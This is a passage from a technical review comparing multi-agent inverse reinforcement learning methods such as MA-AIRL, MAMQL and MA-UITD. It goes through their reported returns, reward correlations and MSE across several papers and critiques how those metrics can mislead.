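| Both Hare changed to −1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 for every outcome | 1.5 | undefined | undefined | 3 | 0.6 or 1.2 | 0.3 or 0.9 |

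Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change how an agent should play, but it produces by far the largest MSE. The second candidate has the smallest MSE and a perfect Spearman correlation because it ranks the outcomes correctly, yet it halves the hunter's earnings with the 40% partner. It makes a stag worth barely more than a hare, so the hunter gives up on stags too easily. The Nash gap doesn't detect this error because both pure equilibria of the recovered game are also equilibria of the true one.

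A correlation also depends on which outcomes it includes. Researchers often compute it from the demonstrators' behaviour, which rarely includes outcomes they avoid. For example, hunters with a noise of 1 both choose Hare in only about 0.4% of rounds. The third candidate has the wrong sign for that outcome, but its Pearson correlation rises from 0.82 to 0.99 when computed over the hunters' recorded rounds.

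When most true rewards are equal, the Spearman correlation can be low even for a very accurate estimate. Suppose one step in a hundred has a reward of 6 and the others have a reward of 0. An estimate that gives 6 for that step and slightly different values near 0 for the rest has a Pearson correlation of almost 1. Its Spearman correlation is only 0.17, because it ranks 99 steps that should be tied.

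Estimated and true rewards can correlate much more strongly when totalled over an episode than at single steps. Suppose the true reward is constant within each episode but varies between episodes, and each step's estimate has an independent error with the same variance as the true reward. The correlation is 0.71 for single steps and 0.99 for totals over 50 steps, because the errors average out. Adding up rewards also removes most of the effect of potential shaping.

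Return depends on whether the researchers test the policies trained alongside the reward or, more strictly, new agents trained on the finished reward.

### MA-AIRL and later tests of it

In 2019, Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, the imitation method from 2018, on three simulated tasks with two or three agents. They scored the policies trained alongside the rewards. Jeon and colleagues later used two of the same tasks, navigation (the landmark-covering game) and communication (the speaker–listener game).

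| Measure | Navigation: MA-GAIL | Navigation: MA-AIRL | Communication: MA-GAIL | Communication: MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −52.8 | −47.5 | −12.81 | −12.73 |
| Demonstrators' return | −43.2 | −43.2 | −12.71 | −12.71 |
| Return of random agents | −391.3 | −391.3 | −125.8 | −125.8 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

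MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL both closed at least 97% of the gap in return between random agents and the demonstrators. They differed more in how well their reward signals correlated with the true reward. In the navigation task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell sharply during training, as one would expect of ordinary adversarial imitation, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

The third task was a keep-away game with an agent and an adversary. Yu and colleagues paired each learned policy with a demonstrator to test it against a fixed opponent. The demonstrators' agent scored −6.80 against its usual adversary and −7.37 against MA-AIRL's, so the learned adversary was at least as good as the original. The Pearson correlations averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

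These correlations compare whole-episode returns with the learned reward signals. The spreads reported for the two cooperative tasks describe differences between the agents' rewards within a task, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

#### A second implementation

Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce these correlations, but they still found MA-AIRL's rewards more useful than MA-GAIL's. The table shows their results for eight agents in Rover Tower, where each agent's reward depends only on its own observations and action. As before, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the demonstrators' score.

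| Method | Policies trained alongside the reward, 50 demonstrations | The same, 200 demonstrations | New agents trained on the finished reward, 50 demonstrations | The same, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | 63% | 102% | 41% | 39% |
| MA-AIRL | 79% | 103% | 60% | 74% |
| MA-DAAC | 97% | 102% | 82% | 86% |

With 200 demonstrations, the three methods tie when we score the policies trained alongside the rewards, but they differ greatly when we train new agents on the finished rewards.

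Jeon and colleagues' own method, MA-DAAC, may have had an advantage in this test because they trained both the demonstrators and the new agents with its reinforcement-learning algorithm. But when they trained the new agents with MA-AIRL's algorithm in three smaller tasks, the methods ranked in the same order with 200 demonstrations. In the navigation task, new agents scored −89.1 with MA-GAIL's rewards, −70.6 with MA-AIRL's and −69.5 with MA-DAAC's. The last two scores are better than the demonstrators' −77.1.

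Jeon and colleagues' demonstrators always took their most probable action, so they made no random mistakes from which MA-AIRL could infer the size of reward differences. That may be one reason the correlations were lower.

The percentage scale can mislead in competitive games. In keep-away, the pusher scored 114 when both agents moved at random but only 44 when both were demonstrators, because a competent opponent makes its job harder. The scale therefore gives the pusher a higher percentage when it scores fewer points. After training on rewards that MA-AIRL recovered from 200 demonstrations, the pusher scored 40, or 106% on this scale. Pairing each learned policy with a demonstrator avoids this problem.

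#### Adding symmetry

In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed the method for inferring levels of reasoning, tested MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL with up to 20 agents. They also tested a version of each method that uses symmetry. These versions assume that if the whole scene rotates by 90 degrees, the demonstrators' movements rotate with it, and that the same holds for reflections. Four rotations and four reflections therefore turn each recording into eight. The assumption suits robots in an open arena but not road traffic, because reflecting a recording of British traffic would show cars driving on the right.

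In the three tasks, agents had to gather without a fixed meeting point, chase prey that moved 1.5 times as fast as they did, or move in the same direction. Tian and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the number of agents at ten, then varied the number of agents while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. They report that the standard methods did worse as the number of agents grew, while the symmetric versions largely avoided this. They also tested MA-AIRL on real wheeled robots. With the symmetric version, the robots travelled 13% less distance to complete the gathering task and 17% less in the chase.

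There is less evidence about the rewards themselves. Tian and colleagues prove that symmetry cannot raise an upper bound on the reward error, but this doesn't imply that the error itself always falls. Their theorem also treats the group as one decision-maker with a single reward, so it doesn't cover agents with conflicting interests. To check a recovered reward directly, they plotted it for one agent in one randomly chosen state, where only the symmetric version favoured sensible movements.

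### MAMQL's tests

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three games:

- In Gems, two agents move on a grid. Each can collect gems of its own colour, worth 1, or both can stand on purple gems at the same time to collect gems worth 6.
- In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and each gets 10 when either delivers an onion soup.
- At a four-way junction, each of four cars gets 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 in a collision.

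The comparison included two versions of IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that MAMQL adapts. The separate version ignores the other agents' actions, and the joint version gives each agent's critic all agents' actions without averaging over them. The table gives average returns over 1,000 test episodes.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
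| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Separate IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Copying the demonstrators | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Of the learned policies, MAMQL's had the highest return in every game. They nearly matched the demonstrators' return at the junction and reached 90% of it in Gems, but only 54% in Overcooked, where a delivery requires several steps in the right order. In Gems, the agents trained with joint IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up their own gems on the way.

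The most informative comparison in the table is between MAMQL and joint IQ-Learn. Both use the same single-agent method, so the results support averaging over the other agents' actions instead of giving the critic all of them. MAMQL's advantage is largest at the junction, which has the most agents. But the table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so we can't tell how much of the smaller difference in Gems is due to chance.

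#### How much data and training it needed

The paper gives the dataset sizes as 20,000 episodes for Gems, 2,000 for Overcooked and 70,000 for the junction. Elsewhere it describes datasets of 500 to 70,000 steps, and its plots also use steps. Steps must be the right unit, because an Overcooked episode can last 50 steps, so 2,000 episodes could contain 100,000 steps, more than the largest dataset in the paper. The Overcooked data therefore amount to about 40 full-length episodes.

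Haynam and colleagues also trained each method on smaller datasets. MAMQL had a higher return than MA-AIRL and joint IQ-Learn in all three games, and its return fell more slowly as the datasets shrank. This makes it less likely that MAMQL succeeded only because the full datasets covered most of each game.

MAMQL also needed less training. The next table gives the number of training episodes, in thousands, before each method converged to a good policy.

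| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMQL | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 45 | 31 | 43 |
| MA-AIRL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By these figures, MAMQL converged between 3.5 and 8 times as fast as joint IQ-Learn. The table doesn't give a meaningful speed for MA-AIRL, because its identical figures appear to reflect a limit on training time and its returns show that it never reached a good policy in these games.

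#### Reward error

Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL's rewards had an MSE between 3 and 300 times lower than the other methods'. This comparison isn't decisive, because the scale of a recovered reward can dominate its MSE. MAMQL's training objective includes the term x − x²/4 for each demonstrated action's implied reward x. This term is largest when x is 2 and falls as x grows beyond that, so it discourages very large rewards. A competing method without such a limit could recover a reward with the right pattern but a much larger scale, which would give it a very large MSE.

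A useless reward can also have a low MSE in these games. If two cooks deliver one soup in a 50-step episode, the true reward is 10 in one step and 0 in the other 49. A reward of zero everywhere then has an MSE of 10²/50 = 2, which is near the bottom of the plot's scale of 1 to 10,000. The MSE results therefore don't show whether MAMQL's rewards distinguish a delivery from an ordinary step. Correlating the learned rewards with the true ones would have helped, as would training new agents on the learned rewards.

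### MA-UITD's tests

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in three two-agent games. In Simple Spread, the agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The third game was a version of Gems in which half of the demonstrations were cooperative and half were competitive. The table gives returns with discrete actions, averaged over three training runs. For Simple Push, it gives each learned role's return in cross-play.

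| Game | Demonstrators | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.6 | −22.1 | −28.1 | −21.8 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Simple Push, good agent | −7.23 | −7.89 | −7.44 | −7.32 |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 |

MA-AIRL nearly matched the demonstrators in Simple Spread, where MAMQL did much worse. In Gems, MAMQL did better than MA-AIRL. The mixture of demonstrations probably explains part of this reversal, because MA-AIRL assumes a single equilibrium. MA-AIRL's agents never collected a purple gem, although half the gems collected in the demonstrations were purple. Purple gems made up 51% of those collected by MAMQL's agents and 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's.

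MA-UITD had the highest return in each row, but its lead over MAMQL in Gems is uncertain. The difference of 0.37 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.32, because MAMQL's results varied a lot between the three runs.

The methods differ more clearly in the rewards they recover. Zhang and colleagues compared recovered and true rewards at each step of 500 demonstrated episodes kept out of training. The table gives the Pearson correlation first, then the Spearman correlation.

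| Game | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.64, 0.75 | −0.14, −0.15 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.56, 0.37 |
| Simple Push, good agent | 0.58, 0.38 | 0.00, −0.07 | 0.85, 0.55 |
| Gems | 0.23, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.71, 0.32 |

MAMQL achieved higher returns than MA-AIRL in Gems and in both roles of Simple Push, but its learned rewards had lower Pearson correlations with the true rewards in all three cases. MAMQL's critic can lead to good actions even if the separately fitted reward is poor, so the method's return is weak evidence of how accurate its rewards are.

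The same caution applies to MA-UITD, whose agents choose actions using the learned successor features and weights, without retraining on the finished reward. Its high correlations are more direct evidence of reward recovery, but they were measured on transitions like those in the demonstrations, and the researchers chose informative inputs. In Simple Spread, the reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks, which largely determine how well the agents cover the landmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that all the methods had the same information, so the inputs don't explain MA-UITD's lead. However, a correlation of 0.94 may be hard to reach when the analyst doesn't know which quantities matter.

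#### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues tested only MA-UITD, so these results show how well it works but not whether it beats other methods.

| Game | Demonstrators' return | MA-UITD's return | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −33.3 | −36.8 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Simple Push, adversary | −0.06 | −2.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Simple Push, good agent | −6.71 | −8.61 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
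| Gems | 3.34 | 3.98 | 0.66 and 0.64 | 0.29 and 0.31 |

The two correlations for Gems are for the red and blue agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low Spearman correlations to the many steps with similar true rewards, where small errors can reverse the order. This explanation is plausible, since even the almost perfect estimate in the earlier example had a low Spearman correlation, but it doesn't account for the adversary's low Pearson correlation.

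In Gems, MA-UITD's agents got a higher average return than the demonstrators. Cooperation yields more reward than competition in this game, so the result suggests that the agents cooperated more often than the demonstrators did, which is not necessarily better imitation.

### Comparing results across papers

The methods differ so much in what they need and recover that a single ranking would be misleading. The table adds three approaches from earlier sections to those compared above. Its last column lists how researchers scored the rewards and omits the returns of policies trained alongside those rewards.

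| Method | What the analyst needs | What it recovers | Largest number of agents tested | How researchers scored the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium constraints, by Lin and colleagues | Complete policies, dynamics and a prior over rewards | A reward for each player | 2 | Error in the rewards; results of games played with them |
| Single-agent reduction, by Fu and colleagues | Estimates of all policies and a way to solve each agent's problem | A reward for each agent's induced problem | 4 | Nash gap; error in valuations; payoffs against new rivals |
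| Joint estimation, by Peters and colleagues | Equations of motion and a list of cost terms | Weights on the cost terms | 5 | Error in the weights and trajectories |
| MA-AIRL | Demonstrations and an environment in which to run policies | A neural-network reward for each agent | 3 originally, 20 in later tests | Pearson and Spearman; return of new agents |
| MA-DAAC | As for MA-AIRL | As for MA-AIRL | 16 | Return of new agents; Pearson |
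| Symmetric MA-AIRL | As for MA-AIRL, plus known symmetries | As for MA-AIRL | 20 | Plot of one state |
| MAMQL | Demonstrations, an environment and discrete actions | A critic and a separately fitted reward for each agent | 4 | MSE; Pearson and Spearman in a later test |
| MA-UITD | Recorded states and actions | Features of the next state and each agent's weights on them | 2 | Pearson and Spearman |

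The comparisons of MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD don't report Nash gaps, which measure how much an agent could gain by deviating. Haynam and colleagues say that MAMQL's policies satisfy a generalised Nash equilibrium in practice, but they report returns and similarity to the demonstrators rather than this gain. Cross-play in Simple Push tests the learned policies against new opponents, but those opponents are the demonstrators, not agents trained to exploit the learned policies.

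#### Who ran the tests

Each of these methods did best in the paper that introduced it. Haynam and colleagues say they also tuned the competing methods, as do Zhang and colleagues. But researchers know their own method well and choose games that suit the problem it addresses, so it would probably do best even if everyone tried to be fair. Results that recur in different groups' experiments therefore deserve more weight, even when those groups are testing methods that compete with their own.

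MA-AIRL earned only 14% of the demonstrators' return in Gems in both Haynam and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although their versions of the game differ in actions, episode length and demonstrations. But it successfully imitated demonstrators in landmark-covering tasks in experiments by Yu and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. These results suggest that MA-AIRL's performance depends more on the game than on which group implemented it.

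MAMQL's results are more mixed. In Gems, it achieved 90% of the demonstrators' return in its own paper but 72% in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, where it also had the lowest return in Simple Spread. MA-UITD dates from 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

MA-AIRL's reward correlations are harder to interpret. The Pearson correlation was 0.88 in Yu and colleagues' navigation task but 0.64 in Simple Spread, a similar task with fewer agents. The difference could arise because the first figure uses whole-episode returns and the second uses single steps. Jeon and colleagues' failure to reproduce the original values is a more serious concern, but it doesn't show which implementation is more typical.

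#### What the tests vary

Almost all the demonstrators in these comparisons were computer programs trained on the true rewards. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that a noisy-choice model can't capture. The mice in Zhang and colleagues' recordings are real animals, but nobody knows their true rewards, so the rewards recovered from their behaviour can't be scored by correlation or MSE.

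Few of the experiments vary more than one factor at a time. Tian and colleagues changed the number of agents and the amount of data separately, so we can't tell from their results whether larger groups need more data. Jeon and colleagues came closest to a full comparison, because they varied both together in Rover Tower. They also varied the amount of data in their smaller tasks, where it had little effect on imitation. But those tasks differ from Rover Tower in both their rules and their number of agents, so we can't separate the effect of the environment from that of group size.
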